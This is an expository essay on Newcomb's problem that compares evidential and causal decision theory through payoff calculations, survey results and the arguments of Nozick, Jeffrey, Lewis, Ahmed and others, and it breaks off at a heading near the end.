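# Evidential decision theory and the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem

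## Newcomb's problem and the evidential case for taking one box

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already studied you and predicted your choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. You know all this, the contents of the boxes can no longer change, and you care only about money.

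| | Predictor expected one-boxing (million in the opaque box) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two leading theories of rational choice disagree about Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, and an evidentialist takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their expected effects. A causalist takes both boxes, because nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque one.

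William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, invented the puzzle in 1960, according to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In 1974, Martin Gardner let Nozick use a Scientific American column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to answer readers' letters about the puzzle.

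Nozick's two principles are expected utility and dominance. To calculate expected utility, you weight the value of each possible payoff by its probability. If you take both boxes, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and you will get $1,000. If you take one, you will almost certainly get the million. Under the dominance principle, one act is better than another if it does better in every state of the world, provided that your choice cannot affect which state holds. Taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more in each column of the table.

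Schmidtz and Wright (2008) explain in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that the clash between dominance and expected utility depends partly on how you divide the possibilities. Suppose the columns are "the predictor is right about you" and "the predictor is wrong about you". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. One tempting repair is to allow dominance reasoning only when the probabilities of the columns are the same whichever act you choose. Dominance reasoning would then not apply to the original table, and the choice would be based on expected utility.

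Nozick considered this repair and rejected it because of a case he repeated in Gardner's column. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its carriers in middle age and also inclines them toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing scholarship would be a sign that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career cannot alter who the father was. He concluded that dominance fails only where the act influences the state, and that two-boxing is therefore correct. He also warned against relying too heavily on such parallels, because whatever makes the son's case clear and Newcomb's case hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who argues from the parallel must therefore explain why one is harder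 than the other.

### The news value of an act

The expected-utility side of the quarrel came from Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* appeared in 1965. Earlier theory attached one fixed probability to each state of the world. Jeffrey let the probability vary with the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) · V(A and S)

Here A is an act and S ranges over the possible states. P(S|A) is the probability of S given that you perform A, and V(A and S) is how much you value A and S together. V(A) is the news value of A.

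*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam to show why the conditional probabilities matter. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would have more fun not studying, so dominance seems to favor not studying. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. With plausible values for passing and for fun, Jeffrey's formula gives studying a value of 0.1 and not studying a value of −0.6, so she studies.

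The news value of an act is how welcome it would be to learn from a reliable source that you are about to do it, given everything that report would lead you to expect about the rest of the world. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* sums up the theory as taking the action that you most want to learn you will take. Jeffrey saw no real gap between preferring an act as a piece of news and preferring it as a thing to do. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes him as saying that the agent who deliberates "makes the news".

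Now put in a predictor who is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and let value be proportional to money:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The gap is $979,000. If the table's columns are instead "right about you" and "wrong about you", the same products appear in a different order and the totals don't change. Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer for every way of dividing up the states, so an evidentialist, unlike a causalist, never has to settle which division is the proper one.

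Part of the general case for EDT is that it needs only probabilities and values, not the notion of causation, which philosophers still struggle to define. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that if an act's news value is simply how desirable it is, causalists must accept that rational people sometimes choose an act they find less desirable than another open to them. Causalists do accept this, because they think the point of choosing is to bring about good things, not to receive good news.

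### How accurate the predictor must be

Nothing in the calculation requires an uncanny predictor. Write p for the probability that the prediction is right, whichever act you choose. One-boxing has the higher news value when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000

which simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. An evidentialist takes one box as soon as the predictor does very slightly better than a coin. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure payment. With a ratio of ten to one, it would be 55%.

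Many people find taking one box harder to accept at lower accuracies than at 99%. Nozick presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes, though the news values are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) thinks Nozick misjudged what people would do, and notes that recent writers often set the accuracy at only 90%.

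At the other extreme, the predictor never errs. Nobody leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing, so those two cells drop out of the payoff table. The news values become $1,000,000 and $1,000, a slightly wider gap than before, and the evidentialist still takes one box. The boxes are still closed and the act still has no effect on them, but infallibility makes the dominance argument harder to accept. That argument compares what each act would get you within a column, and you are now certain that only one act will ever go with each column. According to an encyclopedia article, *Newcomb's problem*, Nozick recommended one-boxing in this limiting case and two-boxing in all others. David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, would take the thousand no matter how reliable the prediction is. Neal sets the perfect predictor aside because it is hard to see how anyone in the room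 could be absolutely certain of facing one.

"Right 90% of the time" also has two meanings, and the difference matters in EDT. It might mean that 90% of the people who take one box were predicted to do so, as were 90% of those who take both. Jeffrey's formula uses these probabilities. Or it might mean that 90% of "one box" predictions and 90% of "both boxes" predictions come true. Schmidtz and Wright report that Isaac Levi proved, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975), that you cannot infer one from the other.

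Predictions can be highly accurate even when a player's choice barely changes the probability that the million is there. Suppose predictions of one box and predictions of two boxes each come true 90% of the time, but 99.99% of all predictions are "one box". Out of a million players, 999,900 have the money waiting for them. Of these, 899,910 take one box and 99,990 take both. For the remaining 100 players the box is empty; 90 of them take both boxes and 10 take one. So 99.999% of one-boxers find the million, and so do 99.91% of two-boxers. Taking one box rather than two raises the probability of the million by only about 0.0009.

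With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher news value only if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, because a 0.001 chance of a million dollars is worth the thousand you give up. Here the increase is smaller. The news values are about $999,989 for one box and $1,000,101 for two, so the evidentialist takes both. EDT and CDT can thus agree even when the predictor has an impressive record. Neal replies to Levi that one can simply stipulate equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, which is how most authors understand the puzzle. That is a fair reading of the thought experiment, but anyone who meets a real predictor would still have to ask which figure the track record supports.

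### How the predictor might do it

Most discussions don't specify how the predictor makes its predictions. Neal describes a method that uses only present technology, and argues that a mildly accurate predictor is quite feasible. The predictor sorts people into categories, such as whether they have taken a philosophy course or were born in North America. To learn how often people in each category take one box, it deceives a sample of people into believing they face the real problem and observes their choices. The deception is needed because people answer hypothetical questions differently from how they act.

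In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor who guesses the majority choice for each category is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, the predictor can guess "one box" for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one, which makes the guess right for 77% of both groups, far above 50.05%.

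The scheme works as a Newcomb problem only if the players do not know too much. EDT uses the probability of the million given the act *and everything else you know*. Neal discusses a story that some defenders of one-boxing tell, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is one, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. Her classmates have just jeered at someone who did not. Before she decides, she can work out that the box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, so an evidentialist in her place also takes both boxes.

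Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require a detailed simulation of the player's thinking, which is beyond present technology. On a functionalist view of the mind, where the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness, the simulated player would have the same experiences as the real one, so you could not tell which of the two you were. If you are the simulation, your choice determines what goes into the box, so CDT also favors taking one box. Neal grants that some will say this is no longer Newcomb's problem.

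If Neal is right, evidential and causal decision theory disagree only when the predictor is moderately good, and in those cases he thinks two-boxing is correct. That would be awkward for evidentialists, because the cases where one-boxing looks most obviously sensible would no longer favor their theory over causal decision theory. But the argument assumes both functionalism and that a predictor can be highly accurate only by simulating the person choosing, and neither assumption is settled.

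### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Lewis instead derived a realistic version from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis changed the payoffs to match Newcomb's. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or decline it, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines. The payoff table is the one given above, with "the other prisoner declines" in place of "the predictor expected one-boxing".

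He then removed the remaining differences one at a time. The prediction does not have to come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could be used to predict the choice. The best such process is to build a replica of you, put it in a replica of your situation, and see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as your fellow prisoner.

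In a twin prisoner's dilemma the other player reasons as you do, so your choice is evidence of theirs. If you are 99% confident that the two of you will choose alike, declining the thousand has a news value of $990,000 and taking it has a news value of $11,000, so the evidentialist cooperates. Much weaker resemblance would be enough, since the threshold Lewis derives for these payoffs is again 50.05%.

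With more ordinary stakes, the required confidence is higher. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example with prison terms: five years each if both partners confess, one year each if both stay silent, and if only one confesses, eight years for the silent partner and none for the other. If you are 80% confident that your partner will match your choice, you can expect 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 for confessing. EDT therefore favors silence, as it does whenever your confidence is above two-thirds.

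Lewis argued that you cannot consistently cooperate with your twin and take both boxes from the predictor, or defect against your twin and take only one. He did not treat this as support for evidential decision theory. He would take the thousand in both problems, however sure he was that the other prisoner would decide as he did, because the other's choice does not depend on his. The comparison also weakens the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too fantastic to teach us anything, since prisoner's dilemmas are, in his words, "deplorably common in real life".

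### How people divide

Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students, who split almost evenly, and many on each side thought the other half was "just being silly" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Later counts vary widely.

| Who answered | Sample | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Decision theorists in the same survey | 48 | 21% | 73% |
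| First letters to Scientific American, 1973 | 148 | 60% | 25% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson's participants, 1979 | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| Online experiment, two comprehension questions | 99 | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Online experiment, four comprehension questions | 92 | 33.7% | 66.3% |

The figures for philosophers come from *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, which drew 1,785 respondents. The question was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 30.8% gave some other answer, and the count excludes 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists favor two boxes much more strongly, according to the breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, although there are only 48 people in that group.

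The public, by contrast, has mostly favored taking one box. The 148 letter writers were self-selected and had just read a column with arguments for both sides. Five of them proposed some way of cheating, and 17 rejected the setup as impossible or contradictory. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports a larger tally of 652 readers, 74% of whom favored one box. Shafir and Tversky told their participants that a program from MIT had predicted their choice, and that 92% of those who took one box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. No such program existed, as Neal points out, and the prize was worth about a dollar.

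The two online experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* are the most instructive because they are so alike. A game-show host offers you $1,000, which you may take or refuse. A machine that has never erred in two million predictions has already sent $1,000,000 to your bank account if it predicted that you would refuse. Participants were asked, "What do you do?" In the first experiment 84.8% refused the thousand, the equivalent of one-boxing; in the second only 33.7% did. The second added a sentence explaining that the machine works from information it gathered before the show. It also quizzed participants on what they would win if the machine turned out to be wrong, while the first had asked only about correct predictions. The paper suggests that the quiz probably caused most of the drop, by reminding people that their choice cannot change whether the million is already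 in their account. But the two experiments also used different recruitment platforms, and each excluded about 70% of participants, mostly for failing checks, so the cause remains uncertain.

The experimenters also asked participants to imagine waking the next morning with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would rather learn they had made. A causalist who took the thousand should hope to learn that they had refused it, because refusing is evidence that the million is in the bank. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the thousand preferred to learn that they had taken it.

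## The causal case for taking both boxes, and the evidentialists who accept it

Causalists object to one ingredient of the evidential calculation. In Jeffrey's formula the million is far more probable if you take one box than if you take both, although the predictor filled the box or left it empty before you arrived. Causal expected utility (U) gives the million the same probability whichever act you choose. Call that probability q. Then

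U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is, and the predictor's accuracy does not appear in the calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Howard Sobel argues that two-boxing is better even if the predictor is certain to be right. A one-boxer is then sure to leave with the million, but would have done better by taking both boxes.

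### The causal formulas

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the first full version of the theory in 1978, developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to Lewis. They replaced the probability of a state given an act with the probability of a conditional:

U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, S would result) · V(A and S)

You can be nearly certain that the million is there given that you take one box, and still deny that taking one box would make it more likely to be there. The conditionals "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both, the million would be there" have the same probability, q.

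The formula can give the wrong answer when an act's results depend on chance. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false and get probability zero, so the bet's expected utility is zero. The formula therefore permits a bet that is certain to lose money.

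Lewis's version of 1981 avoids this problem:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now. It may specify only the chances that each act would produce, so it can also cover the case of the coin. For the student deciding whether to study, one hypothesis is that she would pass her exam only if she studied, and another is that she would pass either way. If she gives the first enough weight, causalists will also tell her to study. In Newcomb's problem there are only two hypotheses to consider, that the box is full whatever you do and that it is empty whatever you do.

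James Joyce's 1999 account treats evidential and causal theory as one calculation with two kinds of supposition. If you suppose that you *do* take one box, and revise your other beliefs as if you had learned it, you get Jeffrey's news value. If you suppose that you *were to* take one box, and hold fixed whatever the act would not influence, you get U. Joyce proved that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility. His theorem yields either theory depending on how one reads the probabilities, so the mathematics cannot settle the dispute. Joyce favors the causal reading because he thinks that to evaluate an act is, in words Gallow quotes, "to ask what would happen were it to be done".

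The $1,000 advantage also depends on being sure that your choice cannot affect the prediction. Schmidtz and Wright suspect that this is what people really disagree about. They imagine the box on a distant stage, with someone thumping around underneath and a predictor who also works as a magician. If r is your probability that your choice determines what is in the box, U favors one-boxing as soon as r exceeds 0.001, so a causalist should take both boxes only if at least 99.9% sure that there is no trick.

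### Managing the news

In *Causal decision theory* (1988, a reprint of his 1981 paper), Lewis objected that evidential decision theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". An evidentialist who takes one box gives up a thousand dollars for good news about something no one can now change.

A medical example from the philosopher Huw Price, which appears in Dohrn's *Egan and Agents*, makes the charge more vivid. A hidden pre-migraine state causes both a craving for chocolate and, later, the headache, so eating chocolate is evidence that a migraine is coming. Giving up chocolate would therefore be good news, but it would not prevent the migraine, because eating chocolate does not cause it.

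In *Decision*, Jeffrey assigned numbers to a similar case. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself was harmless. (Smoking does cause cancer, but the example supposes that it doesn't.) Say that a smoker has a 30% chance of carrying the bad gene. Carriers have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. Non-carriers have a 50% chance of continuing and a 1% chance of cancer. The probability of cancer is then 9.3% given that she continues and 2.5% given that she quits. On a scale from 0 (quitting and getting cancer) to 100 (smoking and staying healthy), quitting has the higher news value by 1.8 points. Yet continuing would be better by 4.2 points if she knew she had the bad gene, and by 4.96 points if she knew she didn't. The causalist averages these two differences using the 30%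 and 70% probabilities, which puts continuing ahead by about 4.7 points.

Few people would quit smoking just because smoking is evidence that they have the gene. An evidentialist who agrees with them but still wants to take one box must find a difference between the gene and the predictor.

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) defend one-boxing, but not evidential decision theory, against Lewis's charge of managing the news. They point out that functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends one box. On FDT, you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. FDT doesn't treat the act as news, so one-boxing is not in itself a way of managing the news. They then offer their own case in which they think Lewis's charge is correct.

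In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which has a 90% chance of being red if he will be tortured and a 10% chance if he will not. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. John now sees red. If he is someone who pays, this might be the second round and he might already have paid to make the light red, so red is weaker evidence of torture. In a version where the lights also differ in brightness, so that no two experiences are exactly alike, his probability of torture is 90% if he does not pay and about 87% if he does. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying, while causal and functional decision theory do not. People who pay are tortured as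 often as those who don't.

Arif Ahmed, the leading defender of evidential decision theory, argued in 2021 that a theory is ostrich-like if it recommends tampering with your own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. Evidential decision theory does not recommend the pill, since learning that you are about to take it is not good news about anything else. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but think John's payment is bad enough. Their example seems harder to accept than one-boxing, because John gets neither money nor safety for his dollar. But it requires memory erasure or an exact duplicate of John, so it has little bearing on ordinary choices.

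Causalists also face an ostrich problem, since their theory can tell an agent to ignore bad news. In a case by Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. He currently thinks he is probably not a psychopath, so the causal formula favors pressing. Dohrn observes that Paul would then be ignoring the news that pressing would bring, which is that he is probably a psychopath and will die. Joyce answers that a causalist should decide only after taking in all the evidence that deliberation provides. That may help Paul, but it makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing has the higher causal expected utility at every value of q, the probability that the opaque box holds the million.

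### The friend who has seen inside the box

A friend who has looked into the opaque box and wants you to do well would tell you to take both boxes, whether she saw the million or nothing. You already know what she would say, so you don't need to ask her.

Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, finds this persuasive and states the principle behind it: if you prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. Someone who violates this principle can make plans they will later abandon. If a one-boxer registers a choice, learns what is in the opaque box and can then switch for a small fee, they will pay to take both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains.

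News values do not satisfy the principle. For Jeffrey's smoker, continuing to smoke has the higher news value given either result of a genetic test, but quitting has the higher news value before the test. Schwarz concludes that news value is a poor measure of which act to choose. An evidentialist could equally conclude that the principle is false, so Ahmed looked for a counterexample to it that does not presuppose his own theory.

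In Ahmed's example, you can spend your money on armor for tomorrow's battle or on drink. The armor would greatly improve your chance of survival. Now suppose a time traveler offers to tell you whether you will survive. Ahmed reasons that if you are going to die, the armor is wasted, and if you are going to live, you don't need it. An adviser who knew the outcome would therefore recommend drink either way, but you should clearly buy the armor.

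Schwarz replies that the traveler's news does not clearly favor drink. If you learn that you will die and then decide against armor, you should expect to die of a blow that armor might well have stopped, which gives you little reason to be content with your decision. He suspects that people will react to the armor case as they do to Newcomb's problem, in which case the example helps neither side. A causalist can also limit the principle to questions whose answers the act cannot affect. Ahmed's example does not refute this narrower principle, because armor affects whether you survive. The principle still applies to Newcomb's problem, since taking a box does not affect what is in it, but an evidentialist will ask why causation should determine where the principle applies.

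### The tickle defense

Some evidentialists try instead to show that their theory never recommended one-boxing. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a hidden cause can influence a rational choice only through the chooser's beliefs and desires. Someone who already knows her beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the hidden cause from her act. In the chocolate case, the craving (the "tickle") is the evidence of a coming migraine. Once you have noticed it, eating the chocolate gives you no further evidence of a migraine, so you have no reason to avoid it.

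Khan (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be the hidden cause, A the act, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, which Eells called a metatickle. If C influences A only through T, then A is equally probable with or without C, given T. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so C is also equally probable whether or not the agent does A, given T. An agent who knows T can therefore use the same probabilities as a causalist.

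Eells applied the same argument to the predictor, who he said must have foreseen your choice from something that shapes your beliefs and desires. But a gene for craving chocolate clearly works through a desire you can feel, whereas Newcomb's problem does not specify how the predictor works. If the predictor has also been right 99% of the time about people who knew their own motives perfectly well, then their acts were evidence of the prediction beyond what their motives provided, and the tickle defense does not apply. Lewis also objected that decision theory should advise people who do not know their own minds.

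Brian Skyrms found a problem even for people who do know them. He modeled deliberation as a gradual process in which the chooser moves toward whichever act currently has the higher news value, and her choice becomes weaker evidence about what is in the box as she becomes surer of it. Someone who starts out undecided moves toward taking one box. As she nears certainty, the evidence weakens until taking one box raises the probability of the million by only 0.001, and the two acts then have equal news value. She stops there, almost sure that she will take one box.

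Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the agent need not stop deliberating just because the two acts are tied. In his model she keeps learning about her own attitudes, the remaining correlation shrinks below 0.001, and she reverses course and takes both boxes. He accepts that this can fail if she believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. He calls that situation peculiar, because she would then think that something other than her reasons was influencing her choice. But that belief is a natural way to understand a predictor with an uncanny record, so Huttegger's argument is least secure in the version of the problem most people have in mind.

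### Ratifiability and Jeffrey's changes of mind

Jeffrey himself came to think that news value alone gave the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains that Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to deal with such cases within his own system. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when you suppose that you have decided on it.

The test separates deciding from acting, since you might decide to take one box and then take both. Suppose the prediction matches your decision 99% of the time, whatever you then do.

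| Suppose you have decided on | News value of then taking one box | News value of then taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Once you have decided to take one box, you would do better to take both, so two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not. But suppose the predictor also foresees slips, in which you fail to carry out your decision, so that the prediction follows what you actually do. Taking one box is then good news whatever you had decided, so one-boxing is ratifiable and two-boxing is not. Jeffrey later conceded that his 1983 criterion "proved to break down in certain cases".

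Another difficulty is that some problems have no ratifiable act. In Death in Damascus, Death tells a traveler that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he is good at predicting where she will be. If she decides to stay in Damascus, she should expect him there and wish to flee to Aleppo; if she decides to flee, she should wish to stay. Khan shows that Huttegger's model does not reliably bring evidentialists and causalists together here either. When fleeing has a small disadvantage, the result depends on exactly how the evidence fades during deliberation.

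Jeffrey recast ratifiability in 1988 and 1993, and then gave up the assumption that Newcomb's problem is a decision at all. In *Decision* he argues that when you really decide, the probabilities of your acts must be free to change as you deliberate, and that Newcomb's problem supplies too much information for that. For example, if predictions are right for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and 99% of "both boxes" predictions come true, then the probability that you will take both boxes must be exactly 50%, and it cannot change as you deliberate.

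The arithmetic is right, but the usual statement of the puzzle gives only the first two figures. Jeffrey's broader point does not depend on the third. He thinks a smoker who believes in Fisher's gene is less choosing than finding out what her genes have already made her likely to do. He compares Newcomb problems to Escher's endless staircase, in which every step looks sound but the whole is impossible. He kept this view in his last book, *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* (2004). It allows his theory to avoid the unwelcome verdict, but someone facing the boxes can't use it to decide what to take.

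### Probabilities for your own acts

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn went further and denied that deliberators can assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing between. One common argument for this view is that betting odds can't measure such probabilities. The odds at which you would bet on rain show how likely you think rain is, but if someone offers you a bet that you will take one box, you can take one box and collect. The odds you accept would reflect what you want to do rather than what you expect to do. The standard definition of P(S|A) divides by P(A), so if the act has no probability, P(S|A) is undefined and the evidential argument for one-boxing cannot be made.

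An evidentialist can answer that the calculation never uses P(A) by itself. A player who has seen the predictor's record can be 99% confident of getting the million given that she takes one box, without any opinion about whether she will take one box. It is also hard to see why people should lose all ability to predict their own choices once they start to deliberate. Huttegger, like Skyrms before him, models deliberation as a change in the probabilities people assign to their own acts.

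The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey similarly suggested that your present choice cannot be evidence *for you, now* about anything in the past, although it can be for other people, or for you later. If he was right, evidentialists should always take both boxes. Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, has to reject this. On Ramsey's view, a player would have to accept that 99% of one-boxers find the million and yet treat her own case as an exception merely because she is the one choosing.

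Spohn later switched to defending one-boxing. In a 2012 paper subtitled "Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box", he argued that a full causal model should include the state of mind from which you decide, because it causes your act. The predictor's forecast depends on the same state, so if you evaluate the whole state and not just the movement of your hand, one-boxing has the better effects. Other causalists can reply that by the time you face the boxes, the state of mind that the predictor examined is also in the past.

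### Nozick's decision value

Nozick favored taking both boxes in 1969, but by 1993, in *The Nature of Rationality*, he thought it unreasonable to be fully confident in either dominance or the evidential calculation. Schmidtz and Wright explain that someone fully confident in dominance would take both boxes even if the visible box held only a dollar, while someone fully confident in the evidential calculation would take only the opaque box even if the visible one held nearly a million, and that most people waver in one case or the other.

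Nozick proposed ranking acts by their "decision value", a weighted sum of the two kinds of expected utility:

D(A) = w · V(A) + (1 − w) · U(A)

He also allowed a third term for what an act symbolizes, which this example leaves out. The weight w represents how much force the evidential principle deserves, not the probability that it is the correct theory. Suppose that w is 0.1, so that causal considerations count nine times as much as evidential ones, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

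| Visible sum | Lead of one-boxing in V | Lead of two-boxing in U | Higher decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | One box, by $97,000 |
| $100,000 | $880,000 | $100,000 | Both boxes, by $2,000 |

The switch to taking both boxes comes when the visible sum reaches $98,000. For other weights w on evidential reasoning, it comes at w × $980,000, so a pure causalist takes both boxes at any sum, and even a pure evidentialist does once the sum passes $980,000.

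The formula does not fix w, and people with different weights will still disagree about the middle range. But in the standard problem, with $1,000 in the visible box, the compromise favors one-boxing at any evidential weight above about 0.1%, because the evidential stakes are nearly a thousand times the causal ones.

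## The defense of one-boxing: greater winnings and bets on the past

Evidentialists would give evidential reasoning all the weight in Nozick's formula, and their best-known argument is that one-boxers predictably go home richer. They put it to two-boxers as a taunt: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Ahmed and Price defend the argument in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes their version, which runs roughly as follows:

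1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Therefore causal decision theory commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Ahmed returned to the argument in chapter 7 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), his book defending evidential decision theory. He grants that a player would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque one holds, but he thinks this "looks beside the point". If people played the game repeatedly, those who cared about what they would have won by choosing differently would end up poorer than those who didn't.

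Wells warns in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that the argument is circular if "does better" just means "has the higher news value", since causalists deny that news value is what matters. He thinks evidentialists should instead argue that the best explanation of one-boxers' greater wealth is that they choose rationally.

### Other explanations of the one-boxers' wealth

Gibbard and Harper explained one-boxers' greater winnings by arguing that a good predictor who "rewards predicted irrationality richly" will make irrational people rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose.

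Wells illustrates the reply with a variant in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue nearly always gets $1,000,000 and Green nearly always gets $1,000. But Blue is rich because of her eyes, and she gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. So greater wealth doesn't always come from better choices. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, Blue's choice gives her no evidence about the money, because she already knows her eye color. Evidential decision theory therefore also recommends that she take both boxes.

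Joyce adds that a two-boxer can envy a one-boxer's options without envying her choice. The two-boxer would love to have had the million in front of her, but she would then have taken the extra thousand too. In a passage quoted in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011), Joyce says the one-boxer made an irrational choice "that cost her $1,000".

Ahmed answers that causalists also make choices they could have improved on. Weirich (2015) describes Ahmed's two-stage example in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, the player bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. A causalist may take both boxes and then bet that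 the reliable predictor was right, which leaves her with $25 whatever the prediction was. She would have had $75 either way if she had taken one box and bet on "wrong". Weirich replies that causalists can apply the "could have done better" test to single choices and not to sequences, because a person directly controls only the choice at hand.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed attacks the claim that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, an example used in the debate about free will, someone acts for his own reasons while a bystander stands ready to make him do the same thing if he wavers. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that the bystander deprives the person of the opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this cannot also defend two-boxers by saying that they lacked the opportunity to win more.

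Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, looks for a link between winnings and rationality that a causalist could accept. The two-boxer in his dialogue ends up judging people by the wealth their choices create rather than the wealth they finish with. With a 90% accurate predictor, two-boxers find an average of $101,000 in the two boxes and take all of it, while one-boxers find an average of $901,000 and leave $1,000 behind.

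This standard has an awkward result in another of Gallow's games. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, again 90% accurate, expected you to take Y, and otherwise nothing. People who take X average $10, and people who take Y always get $20. But those who take Y would have averaged $70 more by taking X, while those who take X would have averaged only $10 more by taking Y. The causalist in the dialogue therefore takes X, and has to defend a choice that halves her average winnings.

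### Lewis's standoff

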